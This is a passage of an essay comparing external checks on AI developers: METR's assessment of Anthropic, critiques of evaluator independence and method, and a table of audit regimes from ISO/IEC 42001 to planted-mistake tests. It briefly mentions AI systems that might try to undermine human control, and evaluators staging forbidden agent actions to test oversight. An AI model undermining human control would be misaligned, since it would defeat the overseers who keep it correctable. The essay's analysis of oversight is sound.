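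Few people can do this work. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff to do so. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It therefore has less financial reason than a certification body to please the company it assesses, but friendships could still make its reviewers more lenient.

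Even a large, independent staff would need reliable methods. The lender's auditor knows which borrowers repaid their loans, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. An evaluator can stage a forbidden action by an agent and see whether staff notice, but can't be sure that the action resembles what a dangerous model would do.

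All the arrangements inside developers also depend on the developers' consent. Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support those evaluators. Until a law or contract guarantees access, a developer can end an evaluation that becomes uncomfortable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A buyer could do the same if a supplier refuses to let anyone plant mistakes in its review queue.

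The comparison below gives the strongest claims that each check can normally support, provided the assessors do it well:

| Check | What assessors examine | Period | Who sees the result | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The management system, through samples | A few days a year | The client gets the report; others see the certificate | A procedure exists; to some extent, staff follow it; the scope shows coverage |
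| SOC 2 Type 2 | Controls the company has listed | Usually 3–12 months | Customers, in confidence | Staff follow the procedure, if the report includes it |
| AIUC-1 | Governance and the behaviour of AI agents | The audit and the tests | The company, and customers if it shares the results | A procedure exists; the agent passes decisions to people |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, internal tools, data and staff interviews | Weeks to months | The public, with redactions | Oversight works, including for internal AI, if METR examines it |
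| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, training runs, tests and monitoring | Six weeks to four months where announced | The public, with redactions; a board committee gets Transluce's full findings | Monitoring works in the areas they examine |
| AAL-2 audit (proposed) | One or more systems and company practices | Months | The public gets a summary; the board can get the full report | Staff follow procedures and safeguards work, in sampled areas |
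| Planted mistakes | Reviewers' decisions on cases with known answers | Weeks to months | The company and its auditor, unless they publish it | The review works, for the system they test |
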